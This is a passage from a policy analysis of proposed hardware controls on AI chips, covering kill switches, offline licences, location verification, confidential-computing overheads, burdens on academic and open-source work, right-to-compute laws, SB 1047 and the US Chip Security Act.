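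Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an American industry group, dismissed the concern, telling AFP that "there is no such thing as a kill switch" (*EU wants to break up with US tech*, The Straits Times). That may be literally true of cloud services, but the court's prosecutor still lost his account. Kellerman makes a similar point about the F-35 fighter jet in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. The jet has no hidden switch, but its foreign operators depend on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that the United States controls.

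A switch in the chip would greatly increase an ally's exposure to the United States, though a proponent might conclude that it would change little because the ally is already dependent. A chip in a European data centre is one of the few parts of the American system that the customer physically holds. If relations broke down, an ordinary H100 in Frankfurt would go on working for years, with some difficulty over updates and spare parts, while one that needed weekly licences from Washington would stop within weeks.

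### Abuse by whoever holds the switch

Kellerman describes tracking and remote shutdown as an enormous transfer of power to the United States. A government with that power could put pressure on other countries and customers without shutting down any chips. It could delay licence renewals during a trade negotiation, or tell a customer that the next batch was under review. A licence scheme makes such pressure easy, because withholding a signature is less conspicuous than ordering a shutdown and officials can attribute the delay to paperwork.

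A company that held the switch could misuse it too. A chipmaker could charge for renewals after the customer had paid for the hardware, or refuse them to a customer designing a competing chip. Petrie's proposal to keep the decision away from chipmakers would reduce that risk.

Officials could also harm customers by being too cautious. Guillou found that companies cut him off from more than the sanctions seemed to require, because their compliance departments preferred not to take any risk. Licensing officials would have a similar incentive, since they could expect more blame for one licence that helped a smuggler than for refusing a hundred obscure foreign laboratories. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but foreign customers would still have to trust another country's courts and officials.

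### How far the replies go

Offline licences address some of the security worries. They need no live connection that a hacker could use to send a stop command or watch the chip's work, and isolated data centres can use them. Nvidia's claim about hackers therefore applies to remote commands but only partly to offline licences. The chip's owner still depends on the next renewal, however it arrives.

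Open designs address the suspicion that a chip contains more than its maker admits. Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to check that flexHEG has no secret means of surveillance or control and no deliberate flaws, a check that Clipper, with its classified cipher, did not offer. Firmware on a proprietary chip would be the fastest design to deploy, but they acknowledge that auditors would find it harder to verify than a separate guarantee processor. Spreading the controls throughout a chip would make them hardest to remove but also, they acknowledge, harder for outsiders to audit. An audit would not reassure a customer who objects to the switch itself, even if it proved that the switch worked exactly as described.

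The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends location checks alone. The fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. It points out that the bill expressly does not require kill switches, and argues that a check based on signal timing is neither a switch nor a backdoor, because it could not slow or stop a chip and would be documented software under the owner's control. The fund adds that, unlike Clipper, the check needs no new hardware, cannot read data, and would be run openly by companies rather than by a secret government programme.

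This argument is convincing about the kill switch, because neither a thief nor a technical fault could turn a location check into a way of stopping a data centre. The argument about user control is weaker. The fund quotes Nvidia as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but Nvidia's sentence began with "optional", and a check required by law is not optional in the way that a feature for finding a lost phone is.

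Location checks are also unlikely to satisfy Beijing, whose regulator objected to tracking as well as shutdown. Security specialists say such checks need not weaken a chip, according to TRT World. But the suspicion that tracking will lead to shutdown has some basis. Kellerman quotes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors for chips that deactivate or limit themselves when they enter an unauthorised area. The fund has a better case with allies, because they might gain easier access to chips in return.

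Sharing control among several parties is the most direct answer to fears of abuse. If five authorities hold keys and each is independently unavailable 1 per cent of the time, how often a licence cannot be issued depends on how many of them must sign it.

| Signatures needed | Authorities that must refuse to stop the chips | Keys a thief needs to free the chips | Chance that too few authorities are available |
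|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | About 1 in 20 |

Requiring all five signatures would let any one authority shut the chips down by withholding its own, and would make accidental shutdowns more common than with a single office. Requiring three out of five is a reasonable compromise that largely removes the single point of failure, provided that the authorities do not share software or staff that could fail together. For a stop command or a stricter rule, a high threshold protects the user because fewer refusals are needed to block it. Petrie and Aarne would allow different kinds of update to need approval from different parties. They also note that an update could change the rules for approving later ones, which a majority might use to exclude everyone else.

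The authorities must also have different interests. Clipper split each master key between two agencies, but the same government could obtain both shares, so the split did little for anyone who distrusted that government. An AI licence that needed approval from three American departments would have the same defect.

Sharing control with China might work under a treaty in which both countries accepted the limits. It would make little sense for export controls, because Washington would be giving a say over the chips to the government it was trying to keep them from. Nvidia's premise about trust is therefore hardest to answer in China, where proponents most want the switch. Sharing control with allies would be easier. A European authority could hold the key for chips in Europe, so that Washington could not switch off a data centre in Frankfurt, and it could refuse licences for any chips that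 had gone missing. The United States would have to trust Europeans to refuse those licences, and so far it has not been willing to guarantee them the chips.

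## The burden on research and open-source development

A chip-level limit would burden honest users even if it were secure and the government behind it trustworthy. Critics often group together several burdens on research and open source: slower chips, paperwork, disclosure of unfinished work, less control over software, and an advantage for firms that can afford compliance staff. Different limits cause different burdens, and a university with a few dozen chips would feel some of them much more than others.

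### Lost performance

An offline licence takes almost no computing power, because the chip only has to check a small file every week or two. Limits that rely on attestation or encrypted links take more, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode is the best guide to how much. It encrypts data passing between a server's main processor and its GPUs, and between GPUs, so that the data centre's operator cannot read or alter it. Such limits would need similar protection against the chip's owner.

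Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips with confidential computing on and off. Training took 11 to 13 per cent longer with it on, and 24 per cent longer in one test with 8-bit arithmetic. The calculations were no slower, but encrypting data sent between the chips took extra time. Asad and Grunseid regard this as hardware overhead that software cannot remove.

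When running a finished model, the mode reduced performance by only 1 to 3 per cent with carefully adjusted software, but by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. One reason is that each command takes about 12 microseconds longer to reach the GPU. A test program that sent about 180 commands at every step took 2.4 times as long with the mode on, but only 4 per cent longer when it replayed the commands as a single unit. Asad and Grunseid wrote some of the other fixes themselves, and their employer, Confidential.ai, presumably wants the performance loss to look small. A graduate student with a standard installation would probably see a loss closer to the higher figure.

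Results from an older chip fall in between. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* that the mode reduced a single H100's output by 15 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. They advise operators to plan for 15 to 25 per cent more capacity.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Secure training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long for the worst model. But Nvidia had not yet released drivers for secure training on several GPUs, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own programs. Sending data in larger bundles also cut the worst slowdown to threefold. The later measurements on B200s are better evidence of how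 much speed a new chip would lose.

A university renting 64 chips at an illustrative $2 an hour each would pay about $92,000 a month. If training slowed by 11 to 13 per cent, a month's job would take three or four extra days and cost $10,000 to $12,000 more. The slowdown could be greater, because 64 chips usually fill eight servers and Asad and Grunseid tested only one. The confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data going to another server takes a slower path through the main processors.

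Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of up to 20 per cent might be acceptable if the proposal had high-level support, well above the 5 per cent they suggest for ordinary regulation. Today's confidential mode would add between 5 and 20 per cent to the cost of most training. A design that encrypted only traffic to the wider network would add less, but it would control less of what the chips did.

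### Paperwork and disclosure

Nobody has run a licensing scheme for AI chips, so nobody knows how long applicants would wait. But officials could not consider every licence individually. If each of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 needed a new licence every 18 days, the regulator would have to issue about 120 million licences a year. Officials would have to approve owners and automate the renewals.

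The wait for approval would be worst for newcomers. A large company could keep using its approved chips while it applied for more, but a new laboratory would have none. If 64 rented chips stood idle for a month, the laboratory would lose $92,000 and might miss a conference deadline.

How much applicants must disclose depends on what the regulator asks for on the application form. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that a leak of the regulator's records could cost companies their trade secrets and speed up AI development by revealing a breakthrough to rivals.

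Disclosure poses less risk to fully open projects, which publish their methods anyway, than to a hospital training a model on patients' records or a student whose idea a large laboratory could reproduce in a week. A regulator that had to approve each project's purpose could also discourage research that embarrassed the government, even if it never formally refused a licence.

### Control over software

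The H100 accepts only signed firmware, so adding a licence check to its firmware would not take away a freedom that owners now have. Drivers are different because anyone can edit Nvidia's open Linux driver.

The security module that CNAS proposes could limit researchers' freedom to modify the software that runs their chips. It could stop a chip from operating unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date. If that software included the driver, a researcher who changed a few lines might need the manufacturer to approve the new version. Compulsory updates would close security holes, but they could also prevent researchers from repeating experiments that depended on older versions.

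Researchers could also find it harder to measure their programs' performance. In confidential mode, Nvidia's profiling tool stops tracing GPU activity and the usual GPU timers become unreliable, because precise timings can reveal secrets. People who write fast GPU programs rely on both. A debugging mode restores some measurements, but the designers of a chip-level limit would have to prevent the owner from using that mode to tamper with the usage meter.

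Sealed enclosures would also stop researchers from repairing their own servers. A laboratory with eight servers would lose an eighth of its computing power while it waited for an authorised technician to fix one.

### The older argument against locked computers

People argued over who should control a computer long before anyone proposed limits on AI chips. In the early 2000s, Intel, Microsoft, IBM and other companies promoted "trusted computing". A small security chip would record what software a PC had started and prove it to others, a process called attestation. A film company, for example, could refuse to send a film to a PC running software that might copy it.

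In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing". He argued that it would make computers obey large companies instead of their owners.

In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, suggested a compromise called owner override, which would let owners who were physically at their machines make the security chip falsely report what software was running. This reporting, called attestation, would still help owners detect an intruder, but no company could use it to dictate what software they ran. A chip-level limit cannot allow this override because it has to restrain the owner.

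In a talk in Berlin in December 2011, the writer Cory Doctorow said that nobody knows how to make a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. The nearest substitute, he said, is a computer with hidden software that monitors the owner and overrides their instructions. He expected other industries to demand the kind of control that film and music companies wanted.

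Rohlf (2024), a security specialist, likens the RAND and CNAS proposals for AI chips to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games. He thinks a secure version would be difficult and expensive to build. He also doubts the proposals' premise that larger models are more dangerous, arguing that people usually assume this without data to support it.

Doctorow's argument and the failure of Nvidia's mining limit count mainly against caps that have to detect forbidden kinds of work. Stallman's objection also applies to an offline licence, because someone other than the owner still decides whether the machine runs.

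Events since the trusted-computing dispute partly support both sides. Most new PCs now contain a security chip of the kind Stallman opposed, and their owners can generally still install Linux. CNAS notes that some online games use these chips to prevent cheating. But phones and games consoles often run only software that the manufacturer has approved, so the same technology can support a much more restrictive product.

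The objection based on personal freedom is weaker for a company with 100,000 data-centre chips than for someone with a laptop. Governments already regulate large industrial sites more closely than private homes. The objection would be much stronger against a limit on gaming cards, which people buy for themselves and use for many things besides AI.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to protect access to computing by law. Montana's governor signed the first such act on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) objects to "far-reaching restrictions" proposed by federal and state governments.

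*Right to compute* (2025), in the Montana Code Annotated, protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. It requires government restrictions that infringe the rights to property and free expression to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The code's *Legislative findings* (2025) bases this protection on the state constitution.

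A state rule that stopped every unlicensed AI chip would be difficult to defend as narrowly tailored if the danger came only from enormous training runs. A rule confined to those runs would be easier to defend. But the act offers little protection against the limits in current proposals, because a state law cannot override a valid federal one. The act also restricts only government action, so it would not stop a chipmaker from selling only locked chips.

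Supporters of right-to-compute laws do not reject every kind of off-switch. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* urges Michigan to follow Montana, and says that Montana's law requires companies to create a shutdown mechanism that returns control to humans and to review their risks every year. That mechanism applies to the AI system, not the chip. Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina were considering right-to-compute bills in 2026.

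### California's shutdown duty

Many of the best-known complaints about how kill switches would affect open source are about switches for models. They date from the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, but it would not have required a switch in any chip.

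Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune (2024) that the kill switch requirement in California's SB 1047 would "devastate the open-source community", because developers would hesitate to build on programs that somebody might later delete. She also expected academic research to suffer. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* said the bill would affect open-source developers dramatically, although it did not specifically target them. An open letter, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, called the bill an attack on open source.

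Bengio (2024), a Canadian computer scientist who supported the bill, replied that the duty covered only models still under the developer's control, and that this exception was written for open source. Marcus made the same point in *Dear Fei-Fei*. The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that changes to the bill had reduced the harm to open-source developers but that compliance would still be a significant burden. Li's prediction therefore seems too strong for the version of the bill that Bengio and Marcus described.

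A switch in the chip would have no such exception. A developer cannot shut down other people's copies of a model it has published, but a regulator could stop the chips that run them. The switch would leave the model's files intact but stop everything else running on those chips too. Li's fear that somebody would delete a particular program would not apply, but open-source users would need permission to run any program on those chips.

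Critics of limits on chips themselves have often focused on security and cost. The Chip Security Act, as proposed, would have officials study workload checks and kill switches, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that the act could create new vulnerabilities. Li's complaint is different, and neither is direct evidence of how chip licences would affect academic work.

### The advantage to large firms

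Fortune (2024) reported that opponents of SB 1047 also feared it would concentrate power in a few rich companies. Lemley agreed that Google could set up compliance systems far more easily than a start-up. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, as saying that the bill would place "undue burdens" on AI development. However, some opponents had other interests, including Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, a company that had little need for protection from larger firms.

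Chip licences could burden small owners more than large ones because some compliance costs do not depend on the number of chips. If registration, record-keeping and legal advice cost every owner $200,000 a year, an owner with 64 chips would pay $3,125 per chip each year, more than 10 per cent of an illustrative $30,000 purchase price. An owner with 100,000 chips would pay $2 per chip.

A large firm would also have engineers who could reduce the performance loss. In confidential computing, that loss can differ by more than 30 percentage points between standard and carefully tuned software. A regulator could narrow both gaps by paying for shared compliance services and free, well-tested software, but someone would have to maintain that software for every new chip and AI program.

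### Who a limit would affect

Suppose the university's 64 chips are in the H100's class and run at 40 per cent utilisation, so that each performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. In a 30-day month they do:

64 × 4 × 10^14 × 2,592,000 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 1,500 times below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Running without a break, the university would need 124 years to reach it.

Larger open projects are also below the threshold. The table includes Marin's 535-billion-parameter model and Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its developers published their code and described their training data. Meta, a much richer developer, released the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.

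| Training | Approximate FLOP | Share of 10^26 | Time on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at the university | 6.6 × 10^22 | 0.07 per cent | 30 days |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 per cent | 3 years |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 per cent | 8 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 per cent | 47 years |

A limit on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would affect almost no academic work, but it could affect the largest open-weight models. Newer ones may have come closer to the limit than Llama 3.1 did, although developers do not always publish enough information to tell. An open-weight model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would use five times the limit.

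A limit on each chip, however, would also slow small jobs. Suppose a regulator wants to stop an owner of 100,000 chips from completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Without a limit, those chips could do about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the regulator would have to cap each chip at about a third of what it could otherwise do. If the same cap applied to every chip, the university's one-month job would take three months, even though it is far below 10^26 FLOP.

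The next table compares four owners. The national centre has 4,096 chips, as many as Apertus's developers used.

| Limit | Two gaming cards at home | 64 chips at a university | 4,096 chips at a national centre | 100,000 chips at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No run above 10^26 FLOP | No effect | No effect | No effect on a run like Apertus | Blocks the largest runs |
| Licence for every data-centre chip | No effect | 64 licences at each renewal | 4,096 licences at each renewal | 100,000 licences at each renewal |
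| Every data-centre chip capped at a third | No effect | Loses two-thirds of its capacity | Loses two-thirds of its capacity | Loses two-thirds of its capacity |
| Fast links only within groups of 1,000 | No effect | No effect | Splits the cluster into five groups | Splits the cluster into 100 groups |

The national centre is the most awkward case for proponents. It does public research on a scale that no single department can afford, but a cap on group size could disrupt that research even if the centre's training runs were far below 10^26 FLOP.

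### Exemptions and other replies

O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting gaming GPUs as well as chips not designed for AI. This would protect most hobbyists but not a university with data-centre chips. People could also use the exempt gaming cards to evade the controls.

The exemption might not last. CNAS says that limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs could be useful if the government later restricts their export. It would prefer that chipmakers make gaming and data-centre designs more distinct, which could keep these mechanisms off gaming cards but might make the cards less useful for AI. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that companies could use built-in mechanisms to enforce terms of service that forbid customers from joining gaming cards together for AI training. They present this as an advantage for chipmakers, but it would be a burden on open-source developers who train models this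 way.

Exempting small clusters would help the university much more, but it is easier to abuse. An evader could divide 160,000 chips into 2,500 clusters of 64, then use low-communication training to link some of them. The 2,400 chips in CNAS's smuggling case would need only 38 such clusters. Smugglers would clearly look for exempt chips first, but hiding thousands of clusters costs money and scattered training wastes computation. Rohlf therefore overstates the risk in warning that an adversary will take the easiest route to computation, so there is no protection at all unless every sufficiently powerful GPU carries the limit.

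Automatic licences are a better compromise. Every data-centre chip would carry the limit, but a small owner with an approved identity would receive full allowances without justifying each project. If the regulator found that somebody had diverted the chips, it could stop renewing the chips' licences, whereas exempt chips would run until they wore out.

Small owners would no longer have to wait for each renewal or lose capacity to a uniform cap. But they would still have to register, and a failure at the licensing office could still stop their work. A shell company could pose as a small laboratory, so the regulator would need to check identities and look for owners who controlled many supposedly separate clusters. These checks would bring back some of the paperwork that automatic licences were supposed to remove.

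Privacy-preserving verification addresses the worry about disclosure. CNAS describes a chip that could prove how much computation or which dataset a job used without revealing sensitive data to the person checking. Petrie and Aarne want developers to be able to prove compliance without exposing their methods, with little interference in development and debugging. But the protected hardware behind such proofs can slow training, so more privacy may mean lower performance. A regulator could let fully open projects publish their training records instead, which would help them avoid some of that slowdown.

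Publishing the design of the limit would let researchers inspect it but not change it. TiVo, an American maker of video recorders, published the Linux code in its machines, but the machines would not run altered versions. The Free Software Foundation objected, and in 2007 it revised its main software licence to forbid the practice in consumer products. Being able to read an AI chip's code would not be enough for open-source developers who share this view.

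A regulator could reduce this burden by supplying a few unlocked chips for work on firmware and drivers. A set of 64 with no fast links to other chips would pose little risk of a frontier training run. But somebody could use them to study how the locked versions work, and an attack that succeeded on one locked chip might work on the rest. The regulator would have to either withhold the chips from the researchers most likely to find flaws or give potential attackers a convenient way to practise.

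## What US legislation and Nvidia's own practice have conceded

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Since 2025, the bill's sponsors have given up on requiring kill switches, and most of their changes meet the objections about security and burden. Nvidia reportedly told congressional staff that it could not track its chips, but it now requires some customers to install software that tracks them.

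### From a start-up lock to a location check

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, originally wanted regulators to write rules for both tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He told Reuters in 2025 that he would introduce a bill directing them to do so. He said much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

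The May 2025 bills kept the tracking but dropped the compulsory lock, leaving kill switches only as something for officials to study. Senator Tom Cotton's version called for mechanisms such as periodic check-ins with a server, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of chip diversion or tampering. Foster co-sponsored the House version, which eight members from both parties introduced on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

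Nvidia lobbied against even this. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays what former congressional staff told the news site Semafor. They recalled Nvidia saying in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fake the results. One said a committee had spent six months correcting what the company told other offices.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee overwhelmingly approved the bill in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, and senators added a companion version to their defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to combine the two.

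On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the combined defence bill. Eastland notes that a year earlier Nvidia had led lobbying to strip a different chip measure from the defence bill. This time the measures stayed in. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, as they have every year for half a century.

Negotiators had not released the final text when Eastland reported Scott's approval. Unnamed people familiar with the talks told her that the bill had changed very little.

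### The June 2026 text

The version that most fully shows what legislators accepted is an amendment to the House defence bill that Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga offered on 28 June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for reliably checking whether anyone had illegally diverted them. Before that requirement took effect, the Secretary of Commerce would study possible mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days, and make them final within a year.

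The table matches the bill's main provisions to the objections they answer. The last column compares these provisions with two later descriptions of the bill, Eastland's from December and the one in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) from November.

| Provision in June 2026 | Objection it answers | Evidence that it survived |
|---|---|---|
| No direction to require a kill switch, geofencing or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions | Attackers could capture a switch, and foreign customers would distrust it | Infobae: the system could locate chips but not disable them |
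| No direction to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware | New hardware would be slow and expensive to introduce | None reported |
| No direction to cover chips that are not for AI data centres | Hobbyists and other ordinary users would bear the cost | Partial: Eastland refers to advanced AI chips |
| No direction to cover chips inside the United States | American researchers would bear the cost | Eastland refers to chips sent abroad |
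| Audits or company statements allowed instead of signal checks | Isolated data centres could not use an online check | Eastland refers to location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Waiver if the rules put an undue burden on American competitiveness | Buyers would turn to foreign chips | None reported |
| Estimate of what circumvention at scale would cost | Owners would defeat the mechanism | None reported |

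The evidence is reasonably good for the exclusion of chips inside the United States and for the alternatives to signal checks. The only evidence for the waiver and the cost estimate is the report of minimal changes. Negotiators also had a Senate version to draw on, so the final wording could differ from Huizenga's even if both sides agreed on the substance.

### The limits of the kill-switch clause

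Geofencing means restricting or disabling a chip outside a permitted area. The June text mentions it alongside kill switches as an example of what might hinder a chip's "capability or functionality". A usage cap would also hinder a chip in this way, so the clause appears to cover caps without naming them.

This is a large concession to the security objection, because capturing a location check would not let an attacker stop a data centre.

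The clause prevents anyone from reading the law as an instruction to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid the Secretary to require one. Other parts of the text leave some room for that, because the Secretary would have to examine ways of preventing the "unauthorized use" of chips and could later require improved mechanisms on exports. A future Secretary might argue that an offline licence was such an improvement. Opponents could reply that Congress specifically said it was not asking for kill switches, and that the text requires the Secretary to prioritize reducing security risks. Foreign customers who want a guarantee against a kill switch would need stronger wording.

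### What the other exclusions give up

The clause on hardware changes lets officials use chips that already exist, which helps answer the complaint about delay. But the checks would then depend on software or firmware, the parts of a chip that owners have found easiest to attack. Signal checks often rely on attestation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so an owner who could forge the attestation could make a smuggled chip appear to be in the right place.

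Exempting chips that are not for data centres protects people with gaming cards at home, but it also leaves those cards available for smaller jobs in place of data-centre chips. The text would require the Secretary to revise the list of covered products regularly to keep such chips off it, so officials could not easily extend the rule to gaming cards used for AI.

American universities and start-ups would avoid the burden if their chips stayed in the country, but a foreign university doing the same research would not. A smuggler could also buy chips in the United States that the law did not require to carry the mechanism, then export them secretly. US prosecutors have described a similar route, in which servers left the country, passed through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and went on to China in unmarked boxes, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no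 Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

Custom chips are less of a problem for this bill than for a rule aimed only at Nvidia. The June text covers products by export classification, along with functional equivalents, so it could cover an exported Google or Amazon chip. It would not cover Huawei's chips, because it applies to exports under American law. Factories have no duties under the text unless they design the chips themselves. This removes a cost for manufacturers such as TSMC, but it also means the law would not require them to check customers' designs for the mechanism.

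### Audits, company statements and signal checks

The June text lists several acceptable ways of keeping track of chips, including signal checks and periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. Another is a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable. American companies and subsidiaries would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. These statements, which the text calls attestations, are promises by a company rather than cryptographic proofs by a chip.

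Supporters defend this flexibility. The CAIS Action Fund argues that on-site audits protect data centres that operators keep disconnected from outside networks, since these centres could not answer a server's signals. A hospital or government laboratory might have good reason to prefer an inspector's visit.

Audits are easier to deceive, though. According to Exame, prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors, and that about $510 million of equipment went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The accused have not been convicted, but the alleged speed is a serious problem for any system of occasional visits, because an inspector who came every six months could find everything in order in April and not learn of the loss until October.

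Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the word "periodic" does not require surprise visits, so an owner could prepare for inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism fits the wording. The Commerce Department could fix much of the problem by writing rules that require inspectors to visit at random times and check serial numbers against sales records.

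Cost does not seem to be a reason to prefer audits. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signal checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae, which drew on MIT Technology Review. Infobae's account also describes them as the hardest to evade. If both judgements are right, the Secretary should use signal checks wherever a chip can connect and keep audits for isolated sites. CSET's conclusion is about ways of finding chips, so it does not show that a kill switch would be cheap.

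*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes CSET research on the limits of location checks. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Even a perfect location check would not have stopped those chips from running once they arrived.

### The waiver and the cost of cheating

Legislators also took seriously the fear that restrictions would help foreign chipmakers. The June text would have the Secretary assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year. The Secretary could waive the rules, but only after finding three things:

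- The mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness.
- They are inconsistent with American national security interests.
- Existing export powers have not dealt adequately with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that escape the rules.

Congress would get 30 days' notice of a waiver and a detailed quantitative analysis. The Secretary would struggle to justify a waiver on volume today because Huawei's output is still far below Nvidia's. But the option to waive is a sensible answer to the objection, whose strength depends on future sales. The waiver would matter more if Chinese memory production grew quickly in the 2030s, or if many buyers rejected American chips because of the tracking.

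The bill would also require the Secretary to examine how easily owners could defeat possible improvements to the mechanisms. The first assessment would be due within two years of enactment, with another every year for the next three years. Each would estimate the cost of defeating the improvements at scale, which is much more useful to know than whether one laboratory could defeat a single chip. It would also cover any loss of performance and any new security weaknesses.

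Under the bill, exporters could spend a year using a mechanism before Congress learned how expensive it was to defeat. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the first location rules would be due by the end of 2027, but the first estimate of what it would cost to get round improved mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2028. If that assessment led to stricter requirements, the Secretary would have until the end of 2030 to impose them.

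Supporters can reasonably answer that an imperfect location check is still worth having, since its failure would not stop an honest owner's work. The first rule also covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, so it is hard to argue that officials would have to impose a technology that did not exist.

Huizenga's June text also weakened the basic duty. The committee's March version, as quoted by Rehman, called for checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version called for them to the extent consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations, which would have to be technically feasible and cost-effective. A cautious Secretary could therefore choose a weak mechanism and still comply.

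### The industry's public and private positions

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements untested and possibly infeasible. In a letter, technology and semiconductor trade associations asked for years of further review and wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a mechanism on that scale without deploying it. The fund adds that prototypes already work on H100s and that Nvidia itself has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop".

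In November Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had been much more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that their reaction during technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this" (quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). He acknowledged that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

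Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not neutral evidence. It also conflicts with that of staff who remembered Nvidia saying in 2025 that tracking was impossible. The company may have changed its mind, or different employees may have meant different things. An engineer could believe both that Nvidia could build a location check and that smugglers could fool it. Only the argument that Nvidia could not build one has become weak.

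Nvidia also disputed the need for tracking. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review in October that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant diversion of controlled products compared with the capacity China already had. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia was referring only to documented diversion, so both claims could be true if much of the smuggling is undocumented, but in that case better tracking would be useful.

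Some critics reject the bill even without a kill switch. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, subtitled his November analysis "Building an Attack Surface". An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can try to break in. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) also argues that attaching the bill to the defence bill inhibits debate. That is a fair complaint about procedure, especially when negotiators release the final text only shortly before the vote.

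### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

Nvidia had meanwhile built its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it presented in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends information such as temperature, power use and faults to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), but includes cryptographic attestation only for the two newer generations, which excludes Hopper chips such as the H100.

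Nvidia's monitoring software can estimate which country a chip is in from the time its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers, but it cannot turn the chip off. Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

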